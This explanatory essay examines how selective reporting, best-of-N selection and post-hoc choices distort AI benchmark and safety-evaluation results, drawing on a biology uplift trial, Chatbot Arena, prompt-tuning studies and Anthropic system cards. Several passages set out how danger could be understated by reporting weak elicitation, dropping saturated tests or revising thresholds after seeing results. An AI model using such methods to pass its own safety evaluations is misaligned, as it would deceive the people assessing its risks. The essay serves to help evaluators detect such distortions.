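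A rule of this sort appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer can skip parts of the full risk assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant capability benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".

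The chapter gives no numerical margin or error rate, but it tells developers to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which is closer to a non-inferiority test. If "margin of error" meant only that no score was significantly higher, small benchmarks would make the rule easy to satisfy. The chapter also doesn't name the relevant benchmarks, so how much an all-pass rule protects depends on whether the developer settles the list before seeing the scores.

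### A laboratory trial with several outcomes

A trial of AI help in biology shows how much the conclusion can depend on which outcome is reported. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

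The null hypothesis was that AI access doesn't help. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with AI access divided by the rate without it, so a value above 1 means the AI group did better. The p-values are one-sided.

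| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | 0.025 |

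Someone could reassure the public by citing the main outcome or the DNA task, where the AI group did slightly worse, or raise the alarm by citing other results from the same study. They could report that AI access significantly improved cell growing among the 128 people who attended regularly, that the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner (p = 0.02), or that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

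They published all of these results and led with the one they had registered. They did replace the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts, and they lowered the amount of virus required for success. They made both changes before learning which participants had AI access, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour a particular result.

They also chose not to correct for testing several tasks. This makes a false alarm more likely, and the result for regular attenders (p = 0.025) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes. But it avoids the loss of power that Vaccaro and colleagues warn about, and the trial already had little power. It was designed for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above those observed. Even with a single outcome fixed in advance, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling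 of the odds of completing the core tasks, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

The intervals are more informative than the p-values for a rule-out claim. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to matter. Every upper limit in the table is below 5, so the trial rules out a fivefold increase on each outcome, and by Berger's argument the combined claim needs no correction. With a threshold of 3, the main outcome still passes, but producing the virus and measuring RNA do not. With a threshold of 2, the main outcome fails too, so whether the trial supports a rule-out claim depends on the threshold and the outcome.

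These limits apply to novices using the models of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some readers took the main result as proof that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, while others concluded that the models weren't yet good enough. Their reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, supports the second reading for at least part of the DNA task.

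In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct DNA fragments, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and they think later trials may find more uplift.

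### Choosing a hypothesis or choosing a lucky result

Two accurate studies can give opposite impressions because they measure different things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems at a computer. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But on one benchmark of long virology tasks, average scores were 0.53 with AI access and 0.58 without it.

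These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because AI can help a novice answer questions about biology without helping much with laboratory work. A developer who published only the laboratory result would give a more reassuring picture than one who published only the computer result. Either developer would have chosen which hypothesis to report on without making a type 1 error.

Choosing which danger to report can mislead readers more reliably than luck does. Suppose a model completes 5% of chemical-weapons tasks and 40% of hacking tasks, and the danger threshold for each is 20%. The model will pass a 100-task chemistry test more than 99.9% of the time, correctly showing that it is below the chemistry threshold. But a reader who takes a pass to mean that the model is safe will be misled nearly every time. By comparison, reporting the best of five tests clears a model exactly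 at the threshold by luck about 23% of the time.

Corrections for multiple tests don't help here. Under a Bonferroni correction for five tests, the model would still pass the chemistry test about 99% of the time, because its low score reflects a real lack of ability. Requiring the model to pass both tests does help, since it would almost never pass the hacking test.

Repeating the chosen test on new tasks distinguishes the two problems, because a model that passed by luck will rarely pass again, while the model that is weak at chemistry will keep passing.

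Real results often mix the two. In the laboratory trial, AI access seemed to help with growing cells but not with assembling DNA. The two tasks' risk ratios differ by about one standard error if the tasks are treated as independent, so chance could explain the gap. But the participants' conversations with the models suggest a real difference, because the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells and often produced wrong sequences for the DNA task.

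## Choosing among model versions, prompts and runs

A developer who uses only one benchmark can still select a favourable result by choosing among model versions, prompts and runs. Before a release, the developer usually has several versions of the new model, can prompt each in many ways, and can rerun any of them. Unlike a benchmark that happens to give a good score, the version that scores best may really be better than the others, in which case it makes sense to look for it.

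### How much of the gain is real

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model on one benchmark and publishes the best score. Each score is the version's true quality plus a chance error. Let T be the standard deviation of true quality across the versions and S the standard error of one score. If both follow normal distributions, the best score exceeds the average version's true quality by

m × √(T² + S²)

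on average, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables (1.54 for ten versions and 2.25 for 50). The fraction T² / (T² + S²) of this gain is real, because the winner tends to be a better version. The rest is the winner's curse.

The table applies this to ten versions and the 500-prompt benchmark from the earlier example, where one score has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points.

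| Spread of true quality (T) | Apparent gain | Real share | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 2.1 points | 0% | 2.1 points |
| 0.67 points | 2.3 points | 20% | 1.8 points |
| 1.34 points | 2.9 points | 50% | 1.5 points |
| 2.68 points | 4.6 points | 80% | 0.9 points |

A larger gain from selection can therefore contain less noise. Using more prompts also reduces the noise. With 5,000 prompts and a true spread of 1.34 points, 91% of the gain is real and the overstatement is 0.2 points.

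The overstatement is smaller if all the versions answer the same prompts, because their errors are then correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the S that matters for selection falls from 1.34 points to 0.95.

The false-positive rate still rises. If all ten versions are exactly as safe as the old model, the developer finds a false improvement in at least one of them 24.7% of the time, which is the rate for ten tests with a correlation of 0.5.

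The real part of the gain applies only to the winning version. It supports a claim about the released model if the developer releases that version, but it does not support the claim that the developer's training method usually produces models this good.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. A language model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

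*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and that only the released version's score became public. From January to March 2025, the researchers repeatedly asked the site's anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models that April, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

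An audit counted 27 private versions from Meta but had no access to their scores, so the count shows how much choice Meta had but not whether it released the highest-scoring version. Without such an audit, outsiders would not know the number of versions and could at best put bounds on the bias.

To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and recorded the highest. The main text of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, but an appendix, referring to the same graph, reports 50 points for 20 versions. Both cannot be right, because the gain rises with the number of versions. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. The description of the simulation does not give the standard deviation, so readers cannot use it to tell which figure is correct.

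LMArena, which runs the site, objected to the simulation. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulated gain depends entirely on the chosen spread and mixes real differences between versions with sampling noise. LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports that noise contributed about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The response adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

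The two sides roughly agree on how much noise inflates the best score. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a standard error of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes and a bias of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical versions. Their approximation, √(2 ln N), is too high for 50 versions. With the exact value of m, the bias is 14.3 points, not far from LMArena's 11. For 27 identical versions, it would be about 13.

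Singh and colleagues and LMArena differ mainly over whether the real part of the gain counts as bias. In another of the appendix's examples, the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking the highest-scoring version then gains about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are noise. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and note that it doesn't vanish with more votes. The part that remains is a real advantage of the released version, so LMArena is right that it isn't bias in a claim about that version.

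The objection is stronger for comparisons between developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and showed that the weaker family can rank higher if its developer picks the best of several versions while the other developer submits only one. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, under a policy it published in March 2024. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

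LMArena also said at first that it prevents developers from reporting their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that a developer can look at all the scores and then release the version that did best.

### Two copies of one model

Singh and colleagues also ran a live trial. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

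Each score had an uncertainty interval of roughly ±20 points, so the two intervals overlapped. If they are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear between two identical models more than a quarter of the time. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, called the gap ordinary statistical noise.

A developer who publishes the higher of two scores still benefits from noise. With standard errors of this size, the better of two identical copies scores about 6 points too high on average. Overlapping intervals show that the trial found no real difference between the copies, but they don't prevent this bias.

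A second pair was two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the uncertainty was similar, this gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

New votes gradually remove the part due to noise, because they arrive after the developer has chosen a version. If the earlier votes stay in the average, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. For the best of 50 identical versions with 2,000 votes each, the bias starts at about 17 points and is still about 9 after another 2,000 votes. LMArena said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

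### Different versions for different benchmarks

When Llama 4 came out, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 2025 press report, users were puzzled because Maverick seemed worse than models that ranked below it. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had.

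Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Branford and Kraft (2026) in *The Benchmark Trap*. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier said that other people failed to reproduce the results because of differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

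Choosing a separate version for each benchmark is more misleading than choosing one version for all of them. Even without noise, the published scores describe a combination of abilities that no single model has. For example, a developer could publish a harmful-requests score from a version that refuses almost everything and a needless-refusals score from a version that refuses almost nothing. Both scores would be good, although neither version is both safe and useful. More test questions would not correct this, because each score is accurate for its own version. LeCun's remarks concerned Llama 4's published benchmark results in general and did not mention safety tests.

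### What the score of a tuned prompt should estimate

Developers also search for the prompt that gets the best performance from a fixed model. Tuning programs automate this by writing candidate prompts, scoring them on benchmark questions and keeping the better ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two possible uses of the final score. One is to identify which prompt did best on the search questions. The other is to estimate how well the whole procedure would do on average if someone reran the search with the same computing budget and used the resulting prompt on new questions.

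The highest score from a search tends to overstate the true score, which is usually what a user of the procedure wants to know. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 equally good prompts on 500 questions. The highest score was too high by an average of 4.0 points in one set of simulations and 4.3 in another. In the second set, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. A system with 50 candidates also beat an equally good system with three candidates in 94% of comparisons, because its developer had searched more.

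Their own method, called SIREN, works as follows:

1. The tuning program finishes its search, and the evaluator freezes a shortlist of the prompts it kept.
2. The evaluator takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. The scoring half determines a weight for each prompt, with more weight for higher scores.
4. The evaluator calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
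5. The evaluator repeats the split, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

Within each split, a lucky answer in the scoring half can raise a prompt's weight but not its reported score. Over the ten splits, every question still contributes to both the weights and the reported scores. SIREN computes a confidence interval without rerunning the search, by randomly reweighting the questions and accounting for their effect on the weights as well as on the scores.

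Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two subjects, 11 models, two tuning programs and four computing budgets made 176 combinations. The highest score exceeded the value SIREN is meant to estimate by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning program. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The highest score correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 109 of the combinations, and SIREN did so in 167.

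Most of this difference, however, arises because SIREN estimated something close to the average of the shortlist, while most developers would use the top prompt. SIREN's weights in these experiments were nearly equal, so a prompt scoring 40% received only about 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 30%. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the expected performance of its own rule on new data, the highest score was only 0.22 points too high on average. SIREN's typical error was 0.24 points, and both methods were correct about the benefit of tuning in 165 combinations.

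The large corrections on MMLU-Pro thus came mainly from evaluating a different rule for choosing a prompt. The winner's curse was small, probably because the question pool was large (about 1,000 questions for law), the prompts were tested on the same questions, and some prompts were better than others. The simulations produced a 4-point bias when all the candidates were equally good.

Holding out questions also leaves fewer for picking a prompt and for scoring it. A single split, which picks the top prompt on one part of the pool and scores it on the other, avoided reusing questions but had a typical error of 1.28 points against its own target.

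SIREN treats the shortlist as fixed, so it also does not fully resolve the question about rerunning the search. In one test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search and compared the fixed shortlist's performance with that of the prompts from the new searches. The difference was −0.47 points, with a 95% interval of −2.98 to 1.89, which is too wide to show that the two were equivalent.

### Running the same model again

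Even with a fixed model and prompt, scores vary from run to run, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues had one model answer 1,001 law questions ten times with each of five prompts. For 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs, some of the ten answers were right and others were wrong.

That figure limits what a developer can gain by publishing the best run. Even if the model had a 50% chance of success in each of those combinations, the standard deviation of the score between runs would be only about 0.5 points. The best of ten runs would then be about 0.8 points above the average. On a benchmark of 100 questions with the same instability, it would be about 2.6 points above the average.

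### Why years of reuse did little harm to older benchmarks

Choosing among many versions on the same test set seems to have done little to inflate the best scores in image classification. For years, machine-learning researchers compared thousands of image classifiers on the same few test sets and kept the methods that scored best. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested classifiers on new images collected by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, the best-known of these test sets, but the models kept almost the same order. If the top models' lead had come from selection, they would have lost more accuracy than the others, but they did not. The paper attributed the general fall to slightly harder images.

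*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion using data from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part hidden until the end. Across more than 100 competitions, scores on the two parts usually agreed well.

The size of the test sets explains much of this. Researchers usually report ImageNet accuracy on 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, and real progress over the years was far larger. Another reason, given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019), is that different models make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.8, the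 excess falls from 0.6 points to 0.3.

Researchers also didn't try to exploit the scores, though *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could. An entrant submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%, and combines all the sets by majority vote. With 100 submissions and 500 questions, the combined answers would score about 64%, although they are based on guesses. With 100 submissions and 50,000 questions, they would score about 51%.

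Safety evaluations have less of this protection because many use only a few hundred prompts, and the models being compared may differ by only a point or two. More of the gain from selection is therefore noise. The MMLU-Pro results suggest that selection can still be fairly harmless when choosing from a short list of prompts, each tested on about a thousand questions.

Newer evidence for language models also points to a different problem, in which a model really improves on a benchmark but not elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.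 Testing on new prompts from the same source would not reveal that such a gain is narrow, because the model really is better at those prompts.

### Strong and weak attempts to draw out a danger

Evaluators looking for a dangerous capability also try many prompts, tools and specially trained versions of a model, a process called elicitation. They tend to overstate the danger if they report the most successful attempt and understate it if they report the least successful.

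In the earlier test of 100 tasks, a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 20% of them. Suppose evaluators try ten prompts, and the model's true success rate is 15% with each. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 21% and the lowest about 10%. By choosing which score to report, someone could present the same model as dangerous or as comfortably below the threshold.

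A model exactly at the threshold passes this test 4.7% of the time if the developer chooses one prompt in advance. If the developer tries ten prompts and reports the lowest score, the model passes 38% of the time when the results are independent, and roughly a quarter of the time when they have a correlation of 0.5.

Prompts usually differ in real effectiveness as well, so reporting the highest-scoring prompt distorts the results differently from reporting the lowest-scoring one. A malicious user would also look for a prompt that works, so an estimate of the danger should include the best prompt's real advantage and exclude only the part of its score that is due to noise. If a weak prompt produces a 5% success rate and a strong one 25%, a developer who reports the weak one understates the danger by 20 percentage points, and a larger test of the weak prompt would not correct this error.

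A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 40% of the time. If a malicious user can retry and recognise success, 40% is the relevant figure. Running the whole test ten times and publishing the best total is different, because that total is partly due to luck.

Evaluators can use one set of tasks to find the strongest prompt and a new set to measure it. The new score keeps the prompt's real advantage but not the luck that may have helped it score highest on the first set. The developer must also release the version the evaluators tested, or one that is no more capable.

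Alternatively, they can report that the capability is below the threshold only if the model passes the test with every prompt they tried. By Berger's argument, this keeps the chance of wrongly clearing the model at or below 5% without any correction for the number of prompts. But a model with a true rate of 10% on all ten prompts would pass only 27% of the time if the results were independent. The 5% limit also covers only the prompts the evaluators tried, and a malicious user may find a more effective one.

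## What developers report, and whether they choose after seeing results

The error rates worked out so far belong to imaginary developers who let the results decide what they publish. A real release has an inflated error rate for the same reason only if three conditions hold:

1. The developer had more candidate tests than it reported.
2. It decided what to report after seeing results.
3. The results affected the decision.

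The false-positive rate rises when a favourable result makes a test more likely to be published. Leaving tests unreported does not raise the rate by itself. If a developer runs all ten benchmarks from the earlier example but publishes the one it named beforehand, the rate is still 5%. Choosing after seeing the results does not raise it by itself either. If the developer looks at all ten results and then publishes the benchmark with the newest prompts, the rate stays at 5%, because the age of the prompts is unrelated to chance variation in the results.

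Choosing a benchmark based on the old model's results can also produce false positives, even if the developer hasn't yet run the new model. Suppose the developer picks the benchmark on which the old model gave the most harmful answers. Its score there is partly bad luck, which probably won't recur with the new model. If the two models are equally safe, the new one looks 2.1 points better on average, and the developer finds a significant improvement 24.7% of the time. Developers have an ordinary reason to choose this way, since they tried to fix the old model's weaknesses. Testing both models on fresh prompts brings the false positive rate back to 5%.

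Most of the public evidence is about tests that developers ran but didn't report, and much less shows when or why they left a test out. The audit that counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena, for instance, had no access to the models' scores.

### Benchmarks in release announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these announcements, 112 named at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

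Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. A developer can therefore see a good score first and then decide which ability to present it as evidence of.

These figures show that developers have a great deal of freedom in what they report, because there is no standard list, but they don't show how developers used that freedom. Baack and colleagues consider it unlikely that developers highlighted every benchmark they ran, but they base this on earlier work and had no internal results to compare. They also could not see when developers chose which benchmarks to highlight. Their study is mainly about how companies advertise capabilities, because it leaves out model cards, the technical documents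 in which developers publish many of their safety results.

Fragmentation also has causes other than choosing benchmarks after seeing results. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, and one published in October had few releases left to appear in. Models also need different tests, since some generate images, audio or video, and a speech test is no use for a coding model. A developer that fixed its own list of benchmarks years ago and always published every score would still add to the 63.2% if nobody else used that list. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks it had created.

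If a developer chooses which scores to publish after seeing them, publishing several can mislead more than publishing only the best one. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks like those in the example on two equally safe models and publishes the five largest improvements, which average 2.3 points. A reader who thinks only those five were run would calculate a standard error of 0.85 points for the average and find a significant improvement more than 90% of the time. Even if the developer leaves out only the five worst results and publishes the other 15, the reader's false-positive rate is about 47%.

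Other announcements describe single achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Failed attempts don't weaken a claim that a model can do something at least once, but they matter to a reader who wants to know how often it succeeds.

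Some researchers treat selective reporting as established. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) write in *GardenBench* that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and don't disclose weaker results. They cite two works for this, including the study by Baack and colleagues, whose data contain only benchmarks that developers disclosed.

They also give an example in which an outside group measured 65.22% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, for a Gemini model that Google had reported at 71.8%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Neither sampling error nor a lucky run could explain a gap of 6.6 points, but a difference in prompts, scoring or model version could explain it. The example shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, but not whether Google tried several set-ups before it picked one.

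Evidence about motive is easier to find. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 on problems with benchmarking. Recurring complaints included misaligned incentives and gaming. One of the studies found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could pick such a benchmark and report a real improvement even if the new model is more capable but otherwise no safer.

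### Repeating published scores

An outsider can check a published benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, did this for eight models, one leading model from each developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It tested whether each published score differed from Epoch's own score at the two-sided 5% level. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch's standard errors, shows how large a gap had to be to count as significant.

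| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

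None of the gaps is significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Excluding that figure, six of seven are higher, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's. This is at most weak evidence of exaggeration, and the average gap for the seven is only 1.1 points.

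Even with the largest of Epoch's standard errors, 3.2 points, the check would detect a ten-point overstatement about 88% of the time. It would usually miss overstatements below roughly 4 to 6 points, and would have an 80% chance of detecting one of 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model.

Choosing among runs tends to produce smaller errors than that. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering correctly on a fifth of the 198 questions and answers the rest the same way every time. The standard deviation of its score across runs is then about 1.6 percentage points. A developer who published the best of ten runs would overstate the score by about 2.4 points, and Epoch's test would nearly always miss the error.

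Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so if both published their answers to each question, a paired comparison could detect much smaller gaps.

Reruns can also uncover choices unrelated to luck. After seeing the scores, a developer can pick the subset of questions, the sampling settings or the software that marks the answers. It can also spend weeks tuning prompts for the new model but run the old one with default prompts. Some of this happens by accident, because engineers know their newest model best and notice when it scores lower than they expected. An outsider can repeat the comparison under equal conditions if the developer discloses the set-up.

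Rerunning a published score can't reveal a test that the developer left out. In the example of 20 benchmarks, all five published results could be reproduced exactly and still give a false picture. Developers are also unlikely to omit GPQA Diamond, because it was the most popular benchmark among Western developers in Baack and colleagues' data, and readers would notice if a leading model had no score. Safety tests are less standardised, and outsiders often can't rerun the ones that need a model with its safeguards removed.

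### Biology tests in successive system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its evaluations. Outsiders can look for omissions by comparing successive cards from one developer, because if a test appears in one card but not the next, they know of a test the developer could have run and reported. Anthropic published at least six cards between April and November 2026.

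The table gives selected biology results from four of them. The April figures come from *Section 2*, a summary of one chapter of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Some later figures come from passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card.

| Model | Selected results |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Experts rated its help at 2 out of 4 (median). Protocols written with it had 4.3 critical failures on average. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on long virology tasks. |
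| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Graders estimated that participants' work would have taken 8.4 working days without it. |
| Mythos 5.2, November | The same estimate rose to 15 working days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. |

Anthropic concluded each time that the model was below its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. It also published results that a developer wanting only to reassure would have left out. The 4.3 critical failures, for example, were fewer than the 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, so the newer model was more useful to an attacker. On both virology tasks, Mythos Preview had also passed 0.80, the mark for a "notable" result in the September card. Anthropic still reported such tasks in September, although it could no longer use them to show that a model was below the mark.

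Anthropic's greater freedom is in how it draws its conclusion from the results. The threshold is stated in words, and much of the evidence consists of judgements by a small number of experts. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, a developer can publish everything and decide afterwards how much each result counts, without having to hide or switch tests. Nobody can calculate an error rate for that decision.

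Stating a reason for a conclusion leaves a developer less freedom to choose what to report after seeing results. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already named these weaknesses for the earlier model, so it did not invent them to clear Opus 5.5, although the two models' cards came out only three weeks apart and the testing may have overlapped.

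An argument of this kind has its own multiple-testing problem. If a weapon requires several abilities, a model that lacks any one of them is below the threshold, so the developer has several chances to find one missing. Suppose a dangerous model has all four abilities it needs, and a separate test of each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the ability is missing. If the tests are independent, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of them gives this wrong result.

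However, Anthropic's findings are unlikely to be due to chance, because testers described similar faults in different models. In April they found poor strategic judgement and trouble telling which approaches would work, and in November "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and poor calibration about what was new.

### Saturated cyber tests

Developers often retire a test because it is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress. Suppose an old model fails 3% of the time on a 100-task test and a new one fails 1% of the time. The new model fails a third as often, but a one-sided significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference at most about a quarter of the time.

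Claude Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's card. It could also find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human guidance.

Retiring a saturated test can meet all three conditions, since the developer has a result, sees it and drops the test because of it. Whether this does harm depends on the claim. Dropping the test removes false reassurance if the claim is that a new model is no more capable than the last, because a saturated test would show little difference even if the new model were more capable. But if the claim is that a capability lies below a threshold, a near-perfect score is the strongest evidence against it, and a developer who drops the test as too easy leaves that evidence out.

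The test may be too easy to show danger. A developer can argue this convincingly if it wrote down before testing what a high score would mean.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of the model's capabilities, and did not use saturation as reassurance. In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded two earlier models on "all cyber evaluations we report". That wording allows for unreported tests, and omitting them could make the model look either more capable or safer.

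### AI research and a changed threshold

The third area in these cards is whether a model could automate or greatly speed up AI research. By April, Anthropic was using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A combined index makes it harder to pick out the best result, but only if the developer fixes the benchmarks and their weights before seeing results.

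Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Rewording a threshold can change a verdict as easily as switching tests, so it matters which test results Anthropic had seen by then. The report also discusses unreleased models, and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so Anthropic had probably tested a newer model before it published the new wording. That would mean the change came after some results, but not necessarily because of them. A developer also has good reason to revise a vague or outdated threshold as it learns more about the danger.

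In September, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The results of such a small study could easily be consistent with Anthropic's claim without being a strong test of it.

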